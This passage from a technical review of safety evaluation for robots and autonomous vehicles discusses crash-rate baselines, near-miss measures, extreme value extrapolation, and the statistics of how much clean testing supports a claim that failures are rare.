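Critics also question the comparison itself. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the figures are little evidence of how the cars would perform on a snowy mountain pass. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the mileage records behind the benchmark are annual averages, so Waymo can't compare its cars with people driving at the same hours.

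A third objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a company's cars could beat it without being as safe as a careful driver. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of its cars on roads as they are now. That is a fair answer for public health, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a different comparison. Waymo says no public source gives the crashes and mileage of taxi drivers.

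Waymo also does the analysis itself, although the crash reports are public. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller benefit. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study covered about 50 million miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers'. Waymo's figures for Austin show 79% fewer injury crashes, but they run to 2026 and leave out crashes without injuries. Both results can be right, and anyone quoting either should give the years and crash severity it covers.

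### A baseline for indoor and legged robots

The safe learning benchmarks use plain PPO as their baseline, which is trained to maximize reward without regard to safety violations. Comparing violations against this baseline helps researchers rank algorithms, but it doesn't show whether an algorithm is safer than a system anyone would deploy.

A better baseline is whatever does the job now. For a hospital delivery robot, that might be a porter with a trolley. The porter's safety record is hard to find, because hospitals have no equivalent of police crash reports and traffic counts for their corridors. The closest substitute is workplace injury statistics, which in the United States give injuries per 200,000 hours worked. These cover only employees, so they would include the porter's strained back but not a visitor hit by the trolley. A robot could reduce staff injuries while increasing visitor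 injuries, so a fair comparison would need to count both.

Falls by legged robots should be counted separately. The natural comparison on a flat floor is a wheeled robot, which is much less likely to topple onto someone. On stairs, where most wheeled robots can't go, the comparison is with a person carrying the same load.

In simulation, researchers can create the baseline themselves. They could test a simple hand-written controller, a person steering the robot by remote control, and a robot that does nothing, all in the same layouts. If a trained policy has the same violation count and return as the motionless robot, its low count is not evidence that it can do the task safely.

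### When standing still is the safe choice

Inactivity is sometimes the right choice. A delivery robot that can't see the floor ahead should wait, and a scoring rule that penalised every pause would encourage agents to continue into danger. But stopping also has risks. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and a hospital robot that never sets off leaves patients without their medicine.

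A researcher can first check whether any algorithm has done the task within the cost limit, which helps distinguish a cautious agent from a useless one. On DoggoGoal1, CPO earned 30% of PPO's return at half the permitted cost, so the other algorithms did not have to abandon the task to stay within the limit. On DoggoButton1, no algorithm achieved a comparable result, and we can't tell from the results whether the task is impossible at that limit or the algorithms are poor.

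Another test is to remove the hazards. A cautious robot should start working once its path is clear, while one that never learned to walk will stay where it is. Safety Gym's level 0 environments have no hazards, but some policies can't run in them unchanged because they need input from a hazard sensor. For those policies, the researcher would have to remove the hazards from the original environment and keep the sensor.

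Comparing training runs can also help distinguish caution from failed learning. If agents refuse to drive out of caution, different runs should tend to hold back in the same difficult situations. Tetteh and Fleming tested every MetaDrive run on the same 50 scenarios, and the inactive episodes on the hardest level were concentrated in two of the new method's ten training runs. Whether the car drove seems to have depended more on the training run than on the scenario, which points to failed learning.

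Designers can also build a minimum amount of work into the problem. Pan and colleagues require the robot to reach its target safely with at least probability p, and minimise cost among policies that do. In their tests on a one-legged hopping robot with noisy controls, the robot barely moved and had almost no cost when p was 0. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates for a moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upwards, cost rose sharply and the success rate hardly improved, so it can be better to let a robot abandon its hardest attempts than to require it to finish nearly every time.

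## Near misses and distance from harm

A policy that averages 25 violations per 1,000-step episode has about 975 steps without one, and a binary cost gives all of those steps the same score. A robot scores 0 whether it passes a person at two metres or two centimetres. From two centimetres away, a robot driving straight at the person at 1.5 metres per second would hit them before the end of the next 0.02-second step. The simulator has the positions and speeds of both, but the score doesn't include them.

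Trained agents are especially likely to pass close to obstacles, because the shortest way around an obstacle runs along its edge and an agent gains nothing by leaving more room than the cost function requires. Training that lowers the violation count can therefore leave many close passes in place, or turn some collisions into close passes.

### Ways to measure closeness

A near miss is an event that came close to harm, by a stated measure, without causing it. Road safety researchers study near misses because crashes at any one junction are too rare to learn much from. They call their measures of closeness surrogate safety measures. In the table, x is the gap between a robot and an obstacle, and v is the speed at which the gap is closing.

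| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum separation | $\min_t x_t$ | The smallest gap during an encounter |
| Time to collision | $x/v$ | The time left before contact if neither party changes speed or direction |
| Post-encroachment time | $t_2 - t_1$ | The time between one party leaving a spot and the other arriving there |
| Required deceleration | $v^2/(2x)$ | The braking needed to avoid contact, if the obstacle keeps a steady speed |

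Separation, time to collision and required deceleration can give different rankings of danger. Suppose one robot is 50 centimetres from a person and closing at 1.5 metres per second, while another is 5 centimetres away and closing at 0.15 metres per second. Both have a time to collision of a third of a second, but the fast robot has to brake at 2.25 metres per second squared to avoid contact, and the slow one at only 0.225. The slow robot is therefore more dangerous when judged by separation but much safer when judged by required deceleration.

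The simple formula for time to collision assumes that both parties move along one line. In the plane, a researcher can draw a circle round each of them and find when the circles would touch. If p is the position of one centre relative to the other, w is the relative velocity and R is the sum of the two radii, the time to collision is the smallest positive t that solves

$$\lVert p + w\,t \rVert = R.$$

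If no such t exists, the two are not on a collision course and the time to collision is infinite. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a version for cars that also accounts for steering angle and acceleration.

A simulator can provide nearly all of these measures with little extra computation. Separation, time to collision and required deceleration need only positions, sizes and velocities, which the physics engine updates at every step. The software already calculates a robot's distance from the centre of a hazard circle to decide whether the robot is inside it. Post-encroachment time needs a log of the whole encounter, and it applies only to moving obstacles, because a stationary object such as a vase never leaves its spot. On a real robot, all four measures would also contain sensor error.

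*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews 56 sources on traffic sensing, safety measures and control, and concludes that no single measure is valid everywhere. Simple time to collision suits one car following another, while post-encroachment time suits crossing paths and pedestrians. But post-encroachment time can't be used to trigger the brakes, because it can't be calculated until the encounter is over.

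### Extrapolating from near misses to contact

A count of near misses does not by itself show how often the robot will hit someone. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics concerned with rare events, offers a way to estimate this from near misses. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, explains it with sea walls. An engineer who has ten years of sea-level records but needs a wall that will hold for a hundred can fit a curve to the highest recorded levels and extend it to levels not yet seen. For a robot, the equivalent of a flood is a collision, when its distance from a person reaches zero.

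The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the smallest separation in each encounter. Using one value per encounter keeps the data roughly independent, which the statistics require.
2. Choose a threshold u and keep only the encounters that came closer than u. These are the near misses.
3. For each near miss, calculate the exceedance y, which is u minus the separation. A larger y means a closer pass, and contact corresponds to y = u.
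4. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the exceedances.
5. Read off the probability that y reaches u, and multiply it by the rate of near misses.

The generalised Pareto distribution gives the probability that an exceedance is larger than y as

$$\Pr(Y > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale σ sets how quickly the probability falls as passes get closer. The shape ξ sets how the far end of the curve behaves. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, which never reaches zero. When ξ is negative, the probability reaches zero at $y = -\sigma/\xi$, and larger values are impossible. Statisticians use this family because, for many processes, the values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow it, much as averages approximately follow a bell curve.

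The threshold is hard to choose because a loose one includes ordinary encounters that provide little information about collisions, while a strict one leaves too few near misses to fit a distribution. Analysts usually try many thresholds and look for a range where the shape of the fitted distribution stays about the same.

Consider an invented delivery robot that comes within 0.5 metres of a person 0.4 times an hour. The fitted scale is 0.15 metres. With a shape of −0.1, the chance that a near miss becomes contact is

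$$\left(1 - \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.15}\right)^{10} \approx 0.017.$$

The next table repeats the calculation for other shapes.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes contact | Average time between contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 70 hours |
| −0.1 | 0.017 | 144 hours |
| −0.2 | 0.004 | 608 hours |
| −0.3 | 0 | Contact never happens |

Collecting 100 near misses would take 250 hours, and even that many would hardly be enough to distinguish these shapes. With a shape of 0, 51 of the 100 would be expected to come within 40 centimetres, compared with 49 for a shape of −0.2. Within 25 centimetres, the expected counts are 19 and 13, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet the rates at which the robot hits someone differ almost ninefold between the two shapes.

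Real data have the same problem. Borsos, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?*, fitted this distribution to 48 near misses between cars at a junction. The estimated shape was −0.199, with a 95% interval from −0.436 to 0.036, which includes the shape in every row of the table above. Anyone who publishes a contact rate estimated this way should also give the range of rates that plausible shapes and thresholds allow.

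### Rear-end collisions over 250,000 kilometres

Testing the method requires a case with a known collision rate. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, used about 250,000 kilometres of driving by human test drivers, mainly in Germany and Sweden, and looked only at rear-end collisions. They took their reference rate from German statistics for 2014, when cars covered about 740 billion kilometres and had 2.4 million accidents, almost 16% of them rear-end collisions. They halved the number of rear-end collisions, reasoning that each involves two vehicles, and got one per 3.85 million kilometres. The halving looks like a mistake, because every rear-end collision has a car that runs into the one ahead. Without it, the rate is about one per 1.9 million kilometres.

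They measured closeness by the brake threat number, the required deceleration divided by the most the car can manage, taken as 9.82 metres per second squared. At a value of 1, braking can only just prevent the crash. The recordings contained about 130,000 peaks in this number, and the researchers checked the 1,400 most extreme on video to remove sensor errors. Three thresholds looked statistically acceptable. *TRUST-ME*, the project's public report (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018), reprints the full results.

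| Threshold | Estimated distance between collisions | Lower limit of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.206 | 1.5 million km | Not given |
| 0.26 | 5.7 million km | 0.83 million km |
| 0.351 | Over 10 billion km | 2.8 million km |

The researchers' reference figure of 3.85 million kilometres lies inside all three intervals, and the middle estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of it. If the reference figure is 1.9 million instead, the middle estimate is three times too high, and the interval for the strictest threshold doesn't contain it. That is still fairly close for a method that used no collisions. But the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than 6,000, and one interval runs from 2.8 million to beyond 10 billion kilometres, so wide that containing the reference figure is weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers also judged which threshold was realistic by using crash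 statistics, which a team with a new kind of robot would not have. They found that a threshold of 0.26 gave the estimate closest to 3.85 million, whereas 0.206 comes closest to 1.9 million.

The choice of measure can matter even more than the threshold. Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, also analysed the same driving using time to collision. According to that measure, the cars would never have a rear-end collision. Most of its extreme values came from traffic moving at less than 10 metres per second, where a car can stop in a very short distance, so the measure did not distinguish easy situations from desperate ones. The two robots with a third of a second to spare illustrate the same fault. Time to collision works better for head-on collisions during overtaking, which Farah and Azevedo (2017) studied in *Safety analysis of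 passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, because the driver needs a certain amount of time to get back into lane.

The method is attractive because it needs less driving. With a threshold of 0.337, the second analysis gave 95% confidence that collisions were at least 3.74 million kilometres apart. To reach the same conclusion by counting crashes, the cars would have had to drive 11.2 million kilometres without one, or 45 times the distance the analysis used. This reduction also depends on the threshold. At 0.26, the lower limit was 0.83 million kilometres, which would take about 2.5 million crash-free kilometres to establish by counting crashes, still ten times the distance used.

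### Recordings from driverless cars

Newer studies get near misses from the sensors of driverless cars. In the 2024 study of steering and acceleration, Anis and colleagues used 20-second segments of Waymo recordings from six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They analysed encounters between the human drivers around the Waymo cars, so the results don't describe Waymo's own driving. They defined a crash as a time to collision of zero and compared four statistical models. The model with parameters that varied between sites fitted best, and the estimated risk was highest when vehicles were moving fast or changing speed sharply.

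In *Learning from geometry-aware near-misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) then studied 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, using driverless-car recordings from the Argoverse-2 dataset. They replaced the circles with rectangles of each vehicle's true length and width. They also included near misses with kerbs, medians and barriers, which earlier work had mostly left out even though many severe crashes involve a car leaving the road.

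The predictions were tested using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen dangerous case than for a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Type of near miss | Between junctions | At junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle with vehicle | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Vehicle with kerb, median or barrier | 0.79 | 0.75 |

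These are good scores, but "risk" here means the probability that time to collision falls below a critical value, so the models are good at predicting dangerous near misses. An AUC of 0.89 is not evidence that they predict crashes. AUC also depends only on how the cases are ranked, so it can't be used to estimate whether the crash rate is one per thousand hours or one per million.

### Forecasts against crash records

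Borsos and colleagues compared their forecasts with recorded crashes. They analysed two days of video, from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., at a junction with traffic lights in Minsk, and found 792 encounters between a car turning left and one coming straight on. The junction's records listed five crashes of this type in 11 years, or about one every 800 days. They used both time to collision and T2, the expected time until the second car reaches the point where the paths cross. They tried a second method, which fits a related distribution to the worst value in each block of data.

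| Method | Measure and threshold | Near misses | Predicted time between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values beyond a threshold | Time to collision under 4 s | 48 | 245 days |
| Values beyond a threshold | T2 under 2 s | 130 | 28 days |
| Worst value per block | Time to collision under 5 s | 100 | 5 days |
| Worst value per block | Time to collision under 3.5 s | 31 | 21 hours |

The best forecast has about three times as many crashes as the records, and the worst has about 900 times as many. All the recorded crashes at the junction caused only property damage, which drivers often don't report, so the true gap may be smaller. No plausible amount of underreporting would rescue a forecast of a crash every day. Even the best forecast is fragile. With the scale unchanged, the upper end of the interval for its shape would mean a crash about every two days, and the lower end would mean none ever.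 (This exaggerates the spread somewhat, because a different shape would also change the fitted scale.)

Estimated and recorded crashes matched much more closely in a study in Athens. For *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues filmed a pedestrian crossing for four hours. They recorded 2,844 encounters, of which 54 counted as near misses, with a time to collision of about a second or less. They estimated 0.572 crashes a year, against 0.571 in the records.

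The match is much weaker evidence than it looks. Kalantari and colleagues scaled their model's probability to get a yearly rate, which they call "anchor-calibrated", and they seem to have used the crash record itself to do the scaling. The 95% interval of their preferred model, 0.156 to 1.463 crashes a year, is identical to the interval for the recorded crashes. The unscaled probability was 0.021, which would mean about one crash during the four hours of filming even if it applied only to the 54 near misses. Two other models of the same data gave 1.903 and 0.169 crashes a year after scaling, an elevenfold difference.

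The evidence from crash records therefore supports the method for rough estimates at best, and only with a suitable measure. Ali, Haque and Mannering (2023), in *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory*, reviewed more than two decades of extreme value models and still listed the choice of measure, the sample size and the sampling of extremes as open problems. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, assessed several ways to shorten road tests of driving systems. They found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

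### Crashes that give no warning

Extrapolation works only if collisions are more extreme versions of near misses, and some aren't. A driver who follows too closely will have many near misses before a crash, but a driver who has a heart attack may have none. Nilsson and colleagues acknowledge this and give an equivalent for automated cars. If a car tends to detect objects late, the fault shows up as hard braking long before it causes a crash. But if a control unit with a backup fails, the driving may not be affected until the backup fails too.

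A robot controlled by a neural network might keep a metre away from everyone it recognises but drive at full speed into a person in an unfamiliar costume. Before the collision, its near-miss record would be excellent and would not reveal the danger.

Near misses are best used to study the causes that show up in them, such as small margins and slow reactions. Engineers can test sudden causes separately, for example by disabling components on purpose or showing the robot unusual people and objects. The near-miss estimate then covers one part of the collision rate, so the total can only be higher.

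### The accident pyramid

Safety managers have long pictured accidents as a pyramid, with a few serious injuries at the top and many harmless incidents at the bottom. Herbert Heinrich popularised the idea in 1931 with a ratio of one major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Christer Hydén drew a similar pyramid for traffic in 1987, with crashes at the top and serious, slight and potential conflicts below them. If the proportions were fixed, halving the near misses would halve the crashes, and counting near misses would be enough to measure the risk.

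Researchers dispute both the ratio of near misses to crashes and the shape of the severity distribution. Åse Svensson found in 1998 that conflicts between cars and pedestrians at some junctions had a diamond-shaped distribution, with most of moderate severity and fewer mild ones. Borsos and colleagues describe attempts to match conflict counts with crash counts as inconclusive. One study of junctions with traffic lights found that conflicts accounted for 70 to 77% of the variation in crashes, but other studies found no relationship.

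Extreme value theory does not assume a fixed ratio, because it estimates the shape of the top of the pyramid from each site's or robot's own data. The invented delivery robot shows why this is necessary. Suppose a second robot has twice as many near misses, 0.8 an hour, but a shape of −0.2, compared with 0 for the first. The second robot hits someone about once every 300 hours and the first about once every 70. Ranking the two by near misses would wrongly rate the first robot as safer.

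### Passing close on purpose

A near miss can also be a sign of skill. A warehouse robot that can hold its course to within a centimetre may repeatedly pass a shelf at 5 centimetres with almost no chance of hitting it. A rule that counted each pass as a near miss would penalise the robot for using the aisle well. Many close passes in benchmarks are probably like this, because the agent takes the shortest route the cost function allows.

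Extreme value theory can represent deliberate close passing in principle. If the delivery robot never let anyone come within 10 centimetres, its exceedances would stop at 0.4 metres. With a scale of 0.15, that gives a shape of −0.375 and a forecast of no contact. The test drivers may have done something similar, since their most extreme braking values bunched together well short of a crash, as if they had a limit they would not exceed. But a handful of genuine mistakes among hundreds of controlled passes would hardly affect the fitted curve, even though the mistakes cause the collisions.

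Required deceleration partly solves this problem, because a robot that slides past a shelf is not closing on it and needs no braking. But measures that require a collision course miss close passes. In Minsk, time to collision existed for only 194 of the 792 encounters, because in the rest the cars were not on course to collide. A small change in speed or timing could have put some of them on course. T2 covered all 792, but its forecast was further from the crash record. Similarly, a robot that passes quickly within 2 centimetres of a person's shoulder has an infinite time to collision, and only separation would record how close it came. Researchers therefore need at least two measures, one for distance and one for the effort needed to avoid contact.

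### A near-miss column in a results table

Adding near misses to a benchmark table would take little work. For each test episode, the software could save the smallest separation from each kind of obstacle, the speed at that moment and the highest required deceleration. These measurements could help a designer choose between two policies with no violations by revealing differences that the present score doesn't show. One policy might rarely come within half a metre of a moving obstacle, while the other does so in every episode and often has to brake as hard as it can.

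Reporting near misses alongside collisions would also help explain improvements. If a new algorithm halves the number of collisions but doubles the number of passes within 5 centimetres, the agent has probably learned to steer more precisely around obstacles. If both numbers fall, it has learned to keep its distance, and is more likely to keep avoiding collisions when the floor or motors change slightly.

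A count of near misses would not give the probability of an injury, since the obstacles are not people and the contacts have no realistic force. It would also miss failures that the simulator leaves out, such as a camera that doesn't register a dark coat. Comparing papers would require a common definition, because a count of passes within 50 centimetres measures something very different from a count within 5. If researchers began to train against a fixed threshold of 50 centimetres, agents that keep their violations just under the permitted limit would presumably learn to pass at 51. Publishing the smallest separation from every episode, instead of a count, would make this easy to spot.

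Most benchmark policies touch obstacles so often that researchers can count the contacts instead of extrapolating from near misses. This makes simulators a good place to test how far to trust such extrapolation. A researcher could fit the distribution to near misses from a few hundred episodes, forecast the contact rate, and then count the contacts in a hundred thousand more episodes. Road researchers wait years for the equivalent check and get only five crashes to compare with their forecast.

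Near misses can also be useful without accurately predicting the crash rate. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, simulated the release of an automated driving function and compared two ways of monitoring it, one based on near misses and one that waited for actual failures. The near-miss monitor considerably reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe function. For this use, near misses need to rise before crashes do, which is a much easier condition to meet than predicting the crash rate.

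## How much testing a claim of rarity needs

Running many tests and counting the collisions is a more direct way to estimate how often a robot will hit someone than extrapolating from near misses. But a short test with no collisions isn't conclusive, because a robot with a serious fault can get through it by luck.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of trials, and the outcome of one trial has no influence on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. A robot that fails one time in ten gets through ten trials cleanly 35% of the time, so ten clean trials are poor evidence against a failure rate of 10%. To find which rates the record does count against, a tester sets the chance of a clean run to 5% and solves for p:

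$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The last column below converts trials into driving time for the Point robot, whose episodes last 20 seconds.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Driving time |
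|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 1 minute |
| 10 | 26% | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 14% | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 3.0% | 33 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5.6 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 56 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 1.9 years |

Benchmark results usually come from the upper half of this table. When Ji and colleagues compared implementations of the same algorithms, they used 10 evaluation rounds and about three seeds. (A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so each seed gives a separate training run.) Other papers test each policy for 100 episodes or slightly more. Tests of this size are often enough to measure common events, such as an average of 20 violations per episode, but far too small to show that violations are rare. A Point robot with no violations in 100 episodes could still have a violation in 3% of episodes, or about once every 11 minutes.

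A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show that failures are rare. According to *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), showing with 90% confidence that a policy fails less than 5% of the time takes 45 episodes if none of them fails, 77 if one does, 105 if two do and 306 if ten do.

The confidence level also applies to one test at a time. If 20 teams each run ten trials of a policy that fails 26% of the time, on average one team will see no failures, and that team is the most likely to publish. When GS and colleagues test a policy under nine noise settings, they correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of error among the nine.

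Direct testing therefore can't confirm the rates that machine safety engineers work with. Showing that a robot meets the tolerable injury rate from the earlier example, 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, would take 60 million hours without an injury, or about 6,800 years for one robot running day and night.

### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known version of this argument is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from RAND, an American research organisation. It asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they were no worse, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance.

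Even a car whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would probably fail that test. It would cause 2.4 deaths on average over 275 million miles, and the chance of none would be only 9%. To have a 90% chance of no deaths, a car would have to be about 28 times safer than human drivers. A test that allows for some deaths has to be much longer. Showing a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* puts at 225 years of driving.

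*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model, and similar ones from MobilEye and Volvo, used the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection is right in general but barely affects RAND's two figures. The 275 million miles come from the formula for a record with no deaths, which doesn't use a bell curve, and 5 billion miles would include about 44 deaths, enough for the bell curve to be a fair approximation.

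A more practical reply is to count crashes, which are less rare than deaths. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a system safety mailing list. He estimated that a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. The rates for human drivers in RAND's report support his estimate.

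| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Any crash, including estimated unreported ones | 382 | 0.8 million |

Bishop reasoned that seat belts and airbags will keep preventing most crashes from becoming fatal, whoever is driving. This assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers. A car that avoided every parking scrape but sometimes failed to see a lorry would have a very low crash rate, but could still have a higher death rate than human drivers.

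Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could drive the necessary distance before releasing self-driving cars to the public. That conclusion has held up, because Waymo drove its 270 million miles while running a taxi service.

### Training runs are trials too

Episodes of one trained policy show how that policy behaves. They say very little about the policy that the same algorithm would produce next time, because training starts from random network weights and random experience, and two runs can end in quite different behaviour. If an algorithm produces policies whose true average costs vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and the episodes of one policy vary with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the standard error of the overall average is

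$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}}$$

for m training runs with k test episodes each. More episodes shrink only the second term. With invented values of 10 violations for $\sigma_b$ and 40 for $\sigma_w$, the formula gives the following.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 5.8 |
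| 30 | 10 | 300 | 2.9 |

For the researcher with three training runs, a hundred times more testing barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 300 episodes over 30 runs halves it. The obstacle to adding runs is time, since training usually takes far longer than testing.

The bound for clean trials also applies to training runs. If all three runs produce an acceptable policy, as many as 63% of future runs could still produce an unacceptable one. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026) accepts three seeds as a minimum for reporting the cost of training but asks authors to state that the result is a range, not a confidence interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) treats each of ten complete training runs as one trial. Even with ten successes out of ten, the 95% interval for the success rate starts at 72%.

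The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. A company that installs one fixed policy in its robots needs to test that policy many times, but variation between training runs doesn't matter until it retrains. A researcher who calls an algorithm safe needs many training runs. GS and colleagues tested each policy for 10,000 episodes per noise setting but trained only one policy per algorithm and task, so their bounds are tight for those policies but don't extend to the algorithms.

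### When the code changes the verdict

Two implementations of the same algorithm can also give different results. Ji and colleagues compared their own versions of four algorithms with earlier code on ten tasks. The table shows four of the comparisons, with average episodic cost converted to violations and return given as a fraction of plain PPO's.

| Algorithm and task | Their cost | Earlier code's cost | Their return | Earlier code's return |
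|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS, CarButton1 | 30 | 151 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| FOCOPS, CarGoal1 | 23 | 61 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| PPO-Lag, PointGoal1 | 38 | 19 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| TRPO-Lag, Humanoid velocity | 60 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

On CarButton1, FOCOPS reached 1.21 times the limit in one implementation and 6.02 times in the other. Both results fail, but a reader would draw very different conclusions about the algorithm from each. On CarGoal1, it passes in one implementation and fails in the other. In 17 of the 40 combinations of algorithm and task, the policy stays within the limit in at least one implementation and exceeds it in at least one other.

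Some of the 17 are close enough that a few more training runs might settle them, such as 1.01 times the limit against 0.79. Chance is a less convincing explanation for FOCOPS, because the original code had a higher cost and a higher return on all four navigation tasks. It seems to have traded safety for reward at a different rate. Such a trade can't explain the PPO-Lag result on PointGoal1, where the earlier code had a lower cost and a higher return.

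Published code may not match its paper. Abuelsamen examined 63 robot-hand papers with readable code and found eight whose code contradicted a value in the paper. In one case, a reward term had a weight of 0.1 in the paper but zero in the code.

### Trials that repeat each other

The bound of 3/n assumes independent trials. If a tester runs ten trials in each of ten layouts, the trials within a layout will tend to succeed or fail together, and the hundred results carry less information than a hundred separate layouts would. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is

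$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where m is the number of trials per layout and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same layout. With ρ at 0.5, the hundred trials are worth about 18. A clean record would then support a bound of roughly 15%, not 3%. Time steps are an extreme case, because a robot's position at one step nearly determines its position at the next. A hundred episodes of 1,000 steps are therefore nowhere near 100,000 trials.

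*Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) reports a flaw in the benchmark it uses, which has 200 fixed scenes for a robot arm. In five of them, the software records a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy has done anything meaningful. Every evaluation of every policy included these five scenes, so repeating the test would never have averaged out the error. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%.

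A tester should vary whatever the claim is meant to generalise over. For a claim about unfamiliar objects, Abuelsamen calculates that a margin of ten percentage points requires testing 93 different objects, and more trials with the same few objects can't replace them.

### Ten thousand tests in the wrong conditions

The bound also assumes that the test conditions match those in which the robot will work. GS and colleagues show how much this matters. They counted an episode as a failure if the robot missed its goal or had more than 100 violations, four times the usual limit. On the PointGoal task, their TRPO-Lag policy failed 2.9% of 10,000 episodes, with an upper bound of 3.3%, and passed their 5% standard. When they added random noise to the robot's sensor readings, set to 5% of each sensor's range, the policy failed 38.9% of episodes. Most of those failures were missed goals, but the share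 of episodes with more than 100 violations also rose from 2.1% to 11.2%.

The bound of 3.3% was correct for the conditions tested. Running more noise-free episodes would have tightened it but not brought it closer to 38.9%. Every method for reducing the number of trials has some form of this weakness.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Most trials of a fairly safe robot are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test than in reality, then corrects for it by giving each failure a weight. If P(x) is the probability of situation x in reality and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

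$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where F is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it doesn't. A situation that is 500 times as common in the test as in reality gets a weight of 1/500.

Suppose a delivery robot meets someone stepping out suddenly in one encounter out of 1,000. It hits 2% of those people and nobody else, so its true rate is one collision per 50,000 encounters. Ordinary testing would take about a million encounters to produce 20 collisions. If people step out in half of the test encounters, about 2,000 encounters are enough, which is 500 times fewer. Each collision is then weighted by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, to correct for the extra cases. The estimate is 20 × 0.002/2,000, which is again one in 50,000.

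The saving depends partly on how often people really step out, which the test can't check. If the real frequency is one in 100 rather than one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, however many encounters the tester adds. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that the real distribution is hard to model and that errors in modelling it can bias the guarantee.

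The other is that the robot really is safe in ordinary encounters. The test includes only 1,000 of those, and even if none ends in failure, that is consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, about 150 times the estimated total. A single collision in an ordinary encounter would have a weight of almost 2 and would raise the estimate fiftyfold. Importance sampling saves effort when testers already know where the failures are, but it can miss a kind of failure that nobody thought to include.

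Vehicle researchers have used machine learning to choose which dangerous situations to test. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic in a test to make risky manoeuvres at the right moments. Most driving is uneventful, so they removed the moments that didn't matter for safety from the training data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) continues this approach. It builds P(x) from recordings of real traffic and generates a test environment q(x) with many more safety-critical events.

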